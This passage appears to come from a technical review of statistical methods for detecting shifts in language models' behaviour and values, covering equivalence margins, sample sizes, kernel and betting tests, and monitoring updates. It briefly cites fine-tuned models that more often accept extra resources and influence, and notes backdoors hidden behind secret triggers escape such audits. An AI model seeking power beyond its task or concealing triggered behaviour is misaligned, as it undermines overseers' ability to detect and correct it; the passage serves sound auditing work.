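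The tight bound applies only to the yes-or-no reports. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it expressed less confidence when its computation had been altered. Its confidence alone distinguished altered from unaltered runs with a score of 0.647.

### Margins chosen after the fact

The study of housing attitudes shows how much the conclusion can depend on the margin. Cai and colleagues measured how far support for affordable housing fell when a proposed project moved from two miles away to an eighth of a mile, and how much more it fell among homeowners than among renters. Among human respondents, homeowners' support fell by 0.285 points more than renters' on a four-point scale. The table gives the results for the two models that came closest.

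| Model | Gap from people, 90% interval | ±0.10 | ±0.15 | ±0.20 | ±0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.058 to +0.139 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.041 to +0.232 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The researchers had fixed the ±0.20 margin in advance and labelled the other margins as later checks, so they concluded that Qwen passed and Phi-4 failed. If they had chosen the margin after seeing the results, they could have reported that both models matched people or that neither did.

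Choosing the margin after seeing the interval makes a pass almost meaningless, because some margin will always be wide enough. The examiner can still report the smallest passing margin as a bound. For example, "the rates differ by less than 1.9 points" is a valid conclusion with a 5% error rate. Calling the models equivalent also implies that a 1.9-point difference is too small to matter, which the data can't establish.

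A margin fixed in advance can still be too generous. With a margin of ±0.20, a model could pass even if its extra fall among homeowners were only 0.09 points, less than a third of the human figure. Qwen also passed despite errors that cancelled out. Its extra fall was far too small for Republicans (0.044, against 0.335 in people) and too large for Independents (0.500, against 0.326).

Testing several models raises the risk of wrongly passing at least one. If eight models each differed from the reference by exactly the margin, and the tests were independent, at least one would pass about a third of the time. Choi and colleagues corrected for this when they tested 12 models. No correction is needed when a single model must pass on every behaviour tested, since each extra requirement makes passing harder.

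Some examiners set the margin to give the test enough power with the number of answers they have. Liu and Gandy propose such a rule for their bootstrap test, choosing a margin wide enough for identical models to pass at least 80% of the time. The standard for closeness therefore becomes looser when there are fewer answers. If each answer is scored as a refusal or not, and the refusal rate is 6%, the margin is about ±2.9 points with 2,000 answers from each model and about ±9 points with 200, which is wide enough to include a candidate that never refuses.

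Liu and Gandy acknowledge that margins chosen this way need a more intuitive interpretation, and suggest relating them to outside criteria such as those that define equivalence between drugs. The examiner can still use the calculation in reverse, before collecting any data, to check whether the planned sample could pass identical models at the margin that the consequences require. If it couldn't, the examiner needs to collect more answers.

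### Variation that the interval leaves out

An equivalence test assumes that its standard error captures all the uncertainty. If the standard error omits a source of variation, the confidence interval will be too narrow, and the test will too often pass models that are not close enough. In a difference test, the same mistake would cause false alarms, which people are at least likely to investigate.

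In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026) used TOST to compare systems that turn written instructions into automated workflows for call centres. They tested the systems on 635 instructions, and a judge model decided whether each workflow was valid. GPT-5.3-chat, with extra software to help it build the workflows, succeeded on 80.6%, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5.2 without that software. The 90% interval for the difference was −2.0 to +3.6 points, inside the ±5-point margin they had set in advance.

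GPT-5.3-chat scored 3.5 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 84.1%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.067), but that does not show that the two systems were equal. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −6.4 to −0.5 points, so they would have been equivalent only with a margin of about ±7 points.

Each system produced one workflow per instruction, at temperature 0. The researchers considered variation between repeated runs negligible, but they acknowledge in an appendix that their intervals exclude it and the effect of rephrasing the instructions. Serving noise can make repeated runs differ even at temperature 0. Running each instruction several times and resampling the instructions together with all their answers would include that variation in the intervals.

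Repeated greedy runs would still not show how the systems behave at the temperatures people use. In the patient example, the gap between the two models disappears under greedy decoding, so they would pass a TOST on their greedy answers at any margin.

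## How many samples a small shift in values requires

An examiner who has chosen a behaviour and a margin still has to decide how many answers to collect. Suppose the reference model shows the behaviour in a share p₁ of its answers and the candidate in a share p₂. To detect the gap, a difference test needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers from each model. The value of z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate and is 1.96 for a rate of 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80%, which makes the first factor 7.85. For 90% power that factor is 10.5, so the examiner needs about a third more answers.

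| Rate in reference | Rate in candidate | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 60% | 51 |
| 84% | 76% | 390 |
| 50% | 51% | 39,200 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many answers if the rates stay similar. The number of answers also depends on the starting rate. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes 17 times as many answers as detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, because answers vary most at 50%.

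These figures are slightly too low for small samples, because the formula relies on a normal approximation. For the gap in the first row, the permutation test needs about 60 answers from each model to reach 80% power. Judge errors can raise the required sample size much more. If a judge catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the number in the last row rises from 23,500 to about 222,000, because most of its flags are false positives.

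Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies the same calculation to published rates of misaligned answers in open models, which are often below 1%. Distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Kaplan concludes that, for a single model and a single change, most such results are too small for the measurement to resolve.

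### Showing that a rate has stayed the same

An equivalence test needs a different formula. If both models have the same true rate p and the margin is ±θ, then

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p)/θ²

gives 80% power with a 5% error rate. The 1.28 replaces 0.84 because sampling error can push the result past the margin on either side. With a rate of 2% and a margin of ±1 point, the examiner needs about 3,400 answers from each model. A margin of ±0.5 points raises that to about 13,400.

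This assumes that the candidate hasn't changed at all. If its true rate is 2.5%, it is still within the ±1-point margin, but the examiner needs about 10,900 answers from each model to show that. A test whose sample size was chosen assuming no change will therefore often fail a model that is within the margin.

If a behaviour never appears in n answers, the examiner can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*, and it works because at a rate of 3/n, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, which is close to 5%. Seeing no cases in 300 answers therefore bounds the rate near 1%, and a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 answers with no cases. If one case appears, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

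The rule bounds the rate but gives little information about whether the rate has changed. Suppose an update raises the rate of a harmful answer from 0.05% to 0.5%. The new version will still give no harmful answers in 300 attempts about 22% of the time, and the examiner will then report the same 1% bound for both versions.

### The cost of not naming the behaviour

The numbers above apply to a score that measures one chosen behaviour. A kernel test on the whole text doesn't require choosing a behaviour, but it is much less sensitive to a rare change.

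Suppose an update leaves most answers alone and replaces a share h of them with a new behaviour R. The candidate's distribution is then

Q = (1 − h)P + hR.

The candidate's mean features are the same mixture of the mean features of P and R. Subtracting them from the reference model's gives

μ_P − μ_Q = μ_P − (1 − h)μ_P − hμ_R = h(μ_P − μ_R).

MMD², the kernel distance, is the squared length of this difference, so

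MMD²(P, Q) = h² × MMD²(P, R).

When two models are nearly the same, the sampling error in the estimate of MMD² is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. MMD² itself is proportional to h², where h is the size of the shift. The ratio of MMD² to its sampling error is therefore proportional to n × h², so n must grow as 1/h² to keep that ratio constant as the shift gets smaller.

A score aimed at R needs fewer samples if the behaviour was absent before. Setting p₁ = 0 and p₂ = h in the two-proportion formula gives n = 7.85(1 − h)/h, which grows only as 1/h because nearly every case the examiner finds is evidence of a change. Six cases in the candidate's answers and none in the reference's give a p-value of about 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031, however many other answers there are.

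The table assumes that a kernel test would need 250 answers from each model if R replaced every answer.

| Share of answers replaced | Kernel test on the text | Score aimed at the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25,000 | 80 |
| 1% | 2,500,000 | 790 |
| 0.1% | 250,000,000 | 7,900 |

The smaller sample is enough only if the examiner names the behaviour in advance. A score for refusals, for example, won't show that a model has started to flatter its users. The test also needs more answers if the reference model already shows the behaviour. Detecting a rise from 0% to 1% takes 790 answers, while detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes 3,800.

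The kernel test does better when the change is concentrated in a few prompts, because it squares the difference on each prompt before averaging. If R replaces every answer to one prompt in a hundred, the average MMD² is 100 times smaller than if R replaced every answer to every prompt. If R replaces 1% of the answers to every prompt, it is 10,000 times smaller.

Experiments with mixed answers are consistent with the formula. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) mixed answers from 8-bit models into answers from the originals and ran the kernel test of Gao and colleagues. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version, power was about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The formula predicts that only 4% of the original signal remains at that share. Results for the smaller models are weaker evidence, because the test rarely detected their 8-bit versions even when no original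 answers were mixed in.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, use the same mixture to describe a gateway that sends some requests to a cheaper model. They ask the service for random numbers or strings and count "tells", which are answers that a trained classifier labels as untypical of the reference model. When the substitute produces enough tells, the number of queries needed to detect it is roughly inversely proportional to its share of the traffic. The method has a similar drawback, because the classifier must be trained on labelled answers from possible substitutes.

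### Rates too low to sample directly

Measuring a very rare behaviour accurately takes even more answers than noticing it. If the behaviour occurs at rate p, the standard error of an estimate from n answers is about 1/√(np) times the rate. To measure a rate of one in 10,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, an examiner needs about a million answers.

Several methods try to reduce this number by concentrating on the cases most likely to fail. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts many answers and periodically shifts the sampling budget towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the rare event. It weights each answer to correct for the extra sampling. The method samples only from the original model and needs no training, but it uses the model's internal activity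 to pick which answers to favour, so it doesn't work through an ordinary API.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searches for rare events in a series of levels, raising the severity threshold each time so that about a tenth of the cases from the previous level pass it. Four levels reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000 without having to find anything rarer than one in ten at any level. The experiments measured excessively long answers in ten open-weight models and two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and also measured endless repetition in the open-weight models.

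The method relies on the fact that length and repetition come in degrees. To apply it to a value, an examiner would need a graded score, such as how close an answer comes to recommending deception. The result also depends on the prompts, because the method estimates how often severe answers occur across a chosen distribution of prompts.

Searching for a single bad answer is easier than estimating how often a model gives one, but it doesn't produce a rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes this distinction for its own method, which samples the model's internal activations. To compare two models, the examiner would have to estimate the rate for each and combine the errors of the two estimates.

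### Many prompts or many answers to each

So far, n has been a number of answers, but the examiner also has to decide how many prompts to spread them over. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of variation. Suppose both models answer the same n prompts K times each. The variance of the average difference is

Var(d̂) = [ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K] / n.

Here ω² is the variance of the true gap between the models across prompts, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each model's answers to a single prompt. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the error from variation in the answers, while using more prompts also reduces the error from variation between prompts.

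In this example, each model gives 1,000 answers, the true gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (ω² = 0.01), and each model's sampling variance is 0.12. The smallest average shift that the test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 times the standard error.

| How the examiner spends 1,000 answers | Smallest detectable shift, for prompts of this kind | Smallest detectable shift, for these prompts only |
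|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 4.4 points | 4.3 points |
| 100 prompts, 10 answers each | 5.2 points | 4.3 points |
| 20 prompts, 50 answers each | 7.6 points | 4.3 points |

The last column applies when the examiner cares only about the listed prompts, such as a fixed set of questions in a certificate. The variance between prompts is then irrelevant, and only the total number of answers matters. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) covers the intermediate case, where the examiner samples M items from a fixed benchmark of N₀. The variance from choosing items is multiplied by 1 − M/N₀, so it is zero when the sample includes the whole benchmark.

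For claims about a whole kind of prompt, sampling one answer per prompt is the best use of a fixed budget, as long as new prompts are free. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for an estimate based on log-likelihoods. In simulations from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), repeating every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new items first and then, once the items ran out, rewordings of the instructions.

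Good moral dilemmas take a lot of work to write, so when no more are available, it helps to collect repeated answers to the existing ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variance between answers to the same question was usually larger than variance between questions. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with only 164 questions, comparing two models on the same questions and averaging many answers to each reduced the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers, so the relative size of the two variances may differ for questions about values.

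Some purposes require several answers per prompt. A test whose kernel compares only answers to the same prompt needs at least two answers per prompt from each model, and identifying which dilemma's answers changed requires far more.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the number of answers needed. Miller considers yes-or-no questions on which the model's probability of yes is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) removes the sampling variance but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one answer per question stays the same, and collecting more answers to each question no longer reduces it.

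### Pairing and clusters

Using the same prompts for both models makes the comparison *paired*. If x_A and x_B are the two models' true rates on a prompt, the variance between prompts is

ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B).

Models tend to find the same questions hard, and they may also treat the same requests as dangerous. The covariance is then positive and ω² shrinks. In Miller's example, both models' rates have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, so pairing halves the variance from 1/6 to 1/12. (The paper gives 1/9, a slip that also raises its estimate of the questions needed to detect a three-point difference from about 730 to 969.)

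Ordinary pairing can't reduce the sampling variance, because two models answering the same prompt still sample their words independently. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) shows that matching the models' random seeds can reduce the number of samples needed. When the examiner can do this, detecting the fall from 84% to 76% in the patient example takes about 90 pairs of answers instead of 390 independent answers from each model.

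Clusters of related prompts increase the number of samples needed. If an examiner writes 30 dilemmas and rewords each one five times, the 180 prompts carry less information than 180 separate dilemmas. For clusters of m prompts, where results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimated shift is multiplied by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With six versions of each dilemma and a correlation of 0.4, the variance triples.

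*Clustered standard errors* account for this. The examiner takes each prompt's difference between the models, subtracts the overall average, adds up the results within each cluster and only then squares them:

SE² = (1/n²) × Σ_clusters [Σ_prompts in cluster (dᵢ − d̄)]².

If the deviations within a cluster have the same sign, they add up before being squared, which increases the standard error. For DROP, a test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one. The effective number of questions was therefore about a ninth of the actual number.

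Kaplan measured clustering in questions about values. One set had 30 questions, each in six versions, that tested whether a model declines resources or influence its task doesn't need. Similarity between versions made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large. If the variance tripled, telling 0.4% from 0.9% would take 12,000 replies instead of 4,000. The model that scored the answers contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability, so adding questions would have improved precision far more than using a better scorer.

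### Shifts that cancel

In the earlier example, the rate of yes falls from 84% to 76% on half the dilemmas and rises to 92% on the rest, so the average doesn't change and a test on it can't detect the shift. A test can detect it by squaring the gap between the two models' rates on each dilemma, dividing by the gap's sampling variance, and adding up the results. With 100 dilemmas, this takes about 16 answers per dilemma, or 1,600 answers from each model. If all 100 rates had fallen by eight points, a test on the average would have needed only 390 answers from each model.

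If the examiner can say in advance which dilemmas might shift in the same direction, separate tests need fewer answers. For example, one group might concern honesty towards patients and the other honesty towards their relatives. Testing each group at a threshold of 2.5% would take about 470 answers to detect the fall and 310 to detect the rise, or 780 in all.

Averaging over many behaviours can also hide a large shift in one of them, even if none of the others shift in the opposite direction. In a preliminary run, Kaplan compared a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice with one fine-tuned on correct advice. Across seven kinds of behaviour, the overall rate of aligned answers changed by −2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. But for one of the seven, declining extra resources and influence, the rate fell by about 18 points.

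Selecting the largest of seven changes overstates its size, because which change is largest depends partly on chance. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the behaviours that seemed to have changed and tested again. The fall on the new questions was 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17.

### Testing many values at once

If nothing has changed, an examiner who tests 100 behaviours separately at a threshold of 5% will get five false alarms on average. If the tests are also independent, at least one false alarm is almost certain (99.4%). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, in this case to 0.05%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%.

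The stricter threshold raises z₁ from 1.96 to 3.48, which raises the first factor in the sample-size formula from 7.85 to 18.7. Each test therefore needs about 2.4 times as many answers, and detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 5,500 answers from each model. The number of answers needed per test grows slowly after that, reaching 3.1 times the original number for 1,000 tests. One answer can sometimes serve several tests, but an answer about medical honesty will rarely show whether a model helps with fraud.

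Holm's procedure gives the same protection with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. That may be enough when a person will investigate each reported difference. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either correction to every pair of models in a study, including pairs that a user might prefer not to report.

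If a model must pass all of 100 equivalence tests, the significance threshold needs no correction, but an unchanged model may fail at least one test by chance. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, an unchanged model has about a two in ten billion chance of passing all 100. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 2.6 times as many answers per behaviour, or about 8,700 for a rate of 2% and a margin of ±1 point.

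### Estimating power by simulation

No simple formula gives the power of kernel tests, or of tests with clustered prompts or imperfect judges, but the examiner can estimate it by simulation. The simulation requires a large pool of stored reference answers and a second pool of altered answers, which might come from a copy of the model instructed to give the opposite advice.

1. Draw n reference answers to play the part of the reference sample.
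2. Build a candidate sample of n answers. Take each one from the altered pool with probability h, and otherwise from reference answers that step 1 didn't use.
3. Run the complete test, including cleaning, scoring and any correction for several tests.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and record the share of runs that report a difference. That share is the estimated power.
5. Repeat the procedure for other values of h and n, including h = 0, which gives the false-alarm rate.

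An estimate near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points with 1,000 repetitions and 4 points with 100, the number Gao and colleagues used for each set of prompts. The pools have to be much larger than n, because samples that repeatedly draw the same few answers look more alike than fresh samples would.

*API-TAIL* estimated its test's power this way, with 1,000 simulated audits per setting. In its hardest short-answer case, an older Qwen model replaced some of a newer one's answers. With 200 requests, the test detected the replacement in 9% of audits when 5% of answers were replaced, 33% when 10% were replaced, and 73% when 25% were replaced. Doubling the requests to 400 raised the detection rate for 10% replacement from 33% to 62%.

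When the test only counts answers of one kind, the examiner can calculate the power exactly, as Zhang and colleagues do. Adding an answer can lower the power. Suppose 1% of the reference's answers and 5.9% of the candidate's are tells, and the examiner already knows the reference's rate. With 82 candidate answers, three tells are enough for an alarm and the power is 87%. With 83, the threshold has to rise to four tells to keep the false alarm rate below 5%, and the power falls to 73%. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose a number of queries beyond which the power never drops below the target again. In this example, that number is 93 for a target of 80%. The power also reaches 80% at 72 answers, but later drops below it.

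A simulation is realistic only if its altered answers resemble those a real update would produce. Mixing in blatant refusals will make the test look powerful, but a real update might produce polite evasions that the judge misses.

The share of altered answers is also different from the share of altered training data. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, a known share of them subtly harmful. The table gives the change in how often each copy declined extra resources and influence, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

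| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4.7 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | −15.0 points | −0.9 points |
| 75% | −30.4 points | −1.2 points |
| 100% | −42.9 points | −12.1 points |

With 75% harmful data, the test easily detected the change when the model answered directly but did not detect it when the model reasoned first. Collecting a larger sample with reasoning on would have been a less efficient way to look for the shift than turning reasoning off. Kaplan recommends testing both settings, since many users shorten the reasoning or turn it off to save money.

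### Eight runs and 22 model versions

Detecting a large change takes very few samples. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied an agent that chose among 11 prompting strategies and gave more weight to those that a judge model preferred. The main measurement was how far practice on one kind of task changed the agent's preferences on another. With GPT-4o as the judge, this figure averaged 1.18 (range 0.74 to 1.74) over eight runs in May 2026. In a repeat in June, it was zero in all eight runs.

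The difference was 4.37 standard deviations. Every May result was above every June result, so a permutation test gives a two-sided p-value of 2/12,870, or 0.00016. The paper's "p<0.0001" would be possible only for a one-sided test. With four runs per month, the same complete separation would have given 0.029. But each run combined more than a hundred judgements, so the comparison used far more than eight answers per month.

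Liu attributes the collapse to a silent update of GPT-4o. However, the requests went through a third-party proxy, and the strong effect returned when Liu repeated the experiment through another service on June 27. A fault at the proxy or a substituted model would explain the results just as well. Eight runs were enough to rule out chance, but more runs through the same proxy would not have identified the cause.

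Gradual changes in priorities are much harder to establish. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) tested how models choose between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Each of the ten dilemmas set two of these values against each other. In one, a user who has had a bad day wants help with an immediate resignation letter, and the model can either write it or go through the risks first. The researchers presented 21 wordings of each dilemma with the two options in both orders, for a total of 420 trials per model. They counted a choice only if the model made it in both orders.

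The weight on autonomy fell from the oldest to the newest version in five of six model families, and the average change across all six was a drop of 0.042. A test that used only the direction of change in each family gave a p-value of 0.375, but it had almost no power because six families allow only 64 combinations of rises and falls.

The researchers gained power by using the versions in between, 22 in all. They measured how steadily each value's weight rose or fell with release order, then shuffled that order within each family. Each model's five weights stayed together in the shuffle, which matters because they add up to 1, so a rise in one weight forces a fall elsewhere. The overall p-value was 0.013. After correction for testing five values, the p-value was 0.013 for the fall in autonomy and 0.023 for the rise in equity.

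The result depends on giving more weight to families with more versions. Weighting all six equally raises the overall p-value to 0.18. The researchers argue that a family with only two versions can't show a steady trend. The number of dilemmas limits the result more than the number of trials does, since only four of the ten involved autonomy. More wordings of those four would measure the models' choices on them more precisely, but only new dilemmas could show whether the trend extends to other questions about autonomy.

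## Testing again after each update

Providers update models often, and an examiner may also want to check an API daily in case it changes without notice. If each of 20 independent checks has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm on an unchanged model is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The same problem affects endpoint monitors like those Chauvin and colleagues ran on token probabilities and tied prompts.

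### Repeated looks at one comparison

False alarms also build up within a single comparison if the examiner keeps adding answers and testing again. With 20 evenly spaced tests at the 5% level on a growing sample, the chance of a false alarm is about 25%. This is lower than the 64% for 20 independent tests because successive tests share most of their data, but it approaches 100% as testing continues indefinitely. Li reproduced a common method of monitoring a judge model, which tests a rolling window of recent scores at the 5% level after every new observation. This method raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

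An examiner who checks the results repeatedly during a test can also pass a model that should fail. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated an update that changed exactly 2% of a model's decisions, the limit at which it should fail. An examiner who recalculated an ordinary 95% bound after every five samples, and stopped as soon as it fell below 2%, wrongly passed the update 33% of the time.

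The Bonferroni correction solves the problem when the number of tests is known in advance. For 20 tests, each uses a threshold of 0.25%, which requires about 1.9 times as many answers for the same power. If the number of tests is unknown, the j-th test can use a threshold of 5%/(j(j + 1)). These thresholds never add up to more than 5%, but the tenth is below 0.05%. Both corrections are stricter than necessary when the tests share data, because they allow for the worst case, in which false alarms never coincide.

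### Betting against sameness

*Testing by betting* does not require choosing the number of looks in advance. An imaginary bettor starts with wealth 1 and bets against the null hypothesis on each new answer. The bets are fair if the null hypothesis is true, so a large gain is evidence against that hypothesis.

Suppose the examiner knows that the reference model says yes to the patient question 84% of the time and suspects that the candidate's rate is 76%. Each yes from the candidate multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.76/0.84 = 0.905, and each no multiplies it by 0.24/0.16 = 1.5. If the candidate's rate is still 84%, the average multiplier is

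0.84 × 0.905 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 1,

so the bettor can't expect to gain. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses likelihood ratios of this kind, and also a version that learns the candidate's rate from earlier answers instead of guessing it.

Wealth of this kind is an *e-process*, a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, whatever rule decides when to stop. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that wealth W ever becomes large:

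Pr(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20. If that happened more than 5% of the time under the null hypothesis, the average wealth at stopping would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, but by definition it is at most 1. The examiner can therefore check the wealth after every answer and stop at any time, and the false-alarm rate over the whole test is still at most 5%.

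If the candidate's true rate is 76%, wealth typically grows by about 2% per answer. At a steady 2%, it would grow from 1 to 20 in about 151 prompts (ln 20/ln 1.02 = 151.3), but chance makes the length vary widely. About half the tests would finish within 110 answers, but the examiner would have to allow for a little over 200 to reach 80% power. A single test of fixed size would need about 145, so a test that can stop early uses fewer answers in many cases and more in unlucky ones.

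### A betting test with a tolerance

Richter and colleagues apply this idea to behaviour scores from two models. Theirs is a tolerance test, with the null hypothesis that the distance between the two distributions of scores is at most ε. It repeats these steps:

1. Send the same new prompt to the reference and the candidate.
2. Score both answers from 0 to 1 for the chosen behaviour. Call the scores b and b′.
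3. Pass each score through a small neural network φ, which has been trained only on earlier prompts.
4. Multiply the wealth by S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/exp(ε), and report a difference if the wealth reaches 1/α.
5. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and continue.

The network's outputs stay between −½ and ½, so wealth never becomes negative. The network must be trained only on earlier prompts, because training it on the new scores would mean betting on a known result. A poorly trained network can reduce the test's power but can't raise its false-alarm rate.

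The distance is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network could achieve. If that distance is at most ε, the bet is fair or unfavourable:

E[S] = (1 + E[φ(b) − φ(b′)])/exp(ε) ≤ (1 + ε)/exp(ε) ≤ 1.

The last step holds because exp(ε) is never smaller than 1 + ε.

However, dividing by exp(ε) can make the test much less sensitive. In the patient example, with rates of 84% and 76%, the best bet multiplies wealth by about 1.25 when only the reference outputs yes and by 0.75 when only the candidate does. Without the division, wealth grows by about 1% per prompt and reaches 20 after about 300 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.02, dividing by exp(0.02) removes about 2% per prompt, so wealth shrinks. The test will probably never detect the difference between the models, even though their distance is nearly 0.08, about four times the tolerance. This contradicts the argument by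 Richter and colleagues that an ideal network would eventually detect any distance above the tolerance.

An examiner comparing a single average score can avoid the problem by subtracting the tolerance ε inside the bet, which makes the multiplier 1 + λ(b − b′ − ε), where λ is the size of the bet. This bet is also fair or unfavourable when the average gap is at most ε, and wealth can grow whenever the gap is larger. In the example, wealth would reach 20 after about 530 prompts.

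### What the test detected

Richter and colleagues first tested for any change in toxicity, with ε = 0. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each model during training. Perspective API, a service that estimates how toxic readers would find a text, scored the models' answers. For Llama 3, the test detected a change even in the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 prompts.

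When each original model was compared with itself under different random seeds, the test raised one false alarm in 24 runs for Llama 3 and none for the other two models. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeated after every batch of 25 prompts, raised two false alarms in 24 runs for two of the three models. These results are consistent with the theory, but there are too few runs to clearly distinguish the methods' false alarm rates.

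Next, they trained five copies of Llama 3 on ordinary tasks, such as translation and writing code, and tested them at tolerances from 0.0038 to 0.076. At the lowest tolerances, the test flagged all five copies in every run. The detection rate fell as the tolerance approached each copy's estimated distance from the original. The most toxic copy was trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes. It was even more toxic than a separate model trained to refuse less.

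### Tolerances from harmless changes

The tolerances came from variation that users might already accept. The lowest, 0.0038, was the estimated distance between Llama 3 under its usual sampling settings and the same model with the temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.2, top-p lowered from 0.9 to 0.7 and a longer length limit. The highest was the distance to the model trained to refuse less. Richter and colleagues estimated these distances from how fast the trained network's bets grew, so the tolerances are closer to growth rates than to differences in average toxicity.

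For translation, the tolerance was the distance between Llama 3's scores with a simple prompt and its scores with a prompt that included examples. This was about 0.0072 for the 8-billion-parameter model. When the researchers compared that model with Aya-23-8B, which translates much better, the test detected the difference after 100 prompts in nearly all 32 runs.

The same rule gave a very different result for larger models. Adding examples to the prompt, which was assumed to be harmless, raised the average translation score of Llama 3 70B from 0.079 to 0.121, so the tolerance became 0.0604. Switching to Aya-23-35B raised the score only slightly more, to 0.123. The test detected no difference between Aya-23-35B and Llama 3 70B with the simple prompt in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts.

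An examiner who bases the tolerance on a change of settings has to check that the change is harmless. A higher temperature can raise the rate of harmful answers, and a tolerance based on it would then allow an update that did equal damage. When the test concerns a model's values, hardware differences or rewordings of the same dilemma are a safer basis for the tolerance than a new temperature.

Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't designed for isolated behaviours, such as a backdoor that appears only after a secret phrase. If the prompts never trigger the behaviour, the test gathers no evidence of it. The test also needs a usable score, which is hard to design for behaviours such as deception. When the researchers added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates.

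### Changes that start partway through

A bettor who plays for a long time against an unchanged model usually loses money, even though the game is fair on average. In the patient example with two live models, the bet that is best for rates of 84% and 76% loses about 0.8% per prompt while both rates are 84%. After 500 prompts, wealth has typically fallen from 1 to about 0.014. If the candidate's rate then falls to 76%, the bettor needs about 720 prompts to reach 20, instead of 300.

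Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, address this by adding a new bettor with a wealth of 1 at every observation. Their statistic is the bettors' total wealth,

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λ_t r_t),

where r_t is the return on the latest bet. Bettors who join just before a change haven't had time to lose much.

Adding bettors weakens the guarantee because it tends to raise their total wealth, so a monitor that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm. The method instead guarantees an average of at least 1/α observations before a false alarm. A threshold of 20 would allow a false alarm every 20 observations on average, so a practical monitor needs a threshold in the hundreds or thousands.

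The method also needs only one live model, because it compares each new text with a stored set of texts from before monitoring began. Using a stored set makes the guarantee approximate, but 30 texts were enough in the experiments. The bettor keeps relearning what may have changed, either from embeddings or by prompting a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the texts.

The researchers applied it to clinical notes that an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, drafted before and after a known model update. Every version that kept learning detected the change faster than monitors that looked for a fixed kind of shift. The proposed questions showed that clinicians had to restructure notes or remove unnecessary content less often, which matched what rheumatologists reported. With live traffic like this, a change in what users write or how they edit can also cause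 an alarm. Testing with a fixed set of prompts avoids that ambiguity.

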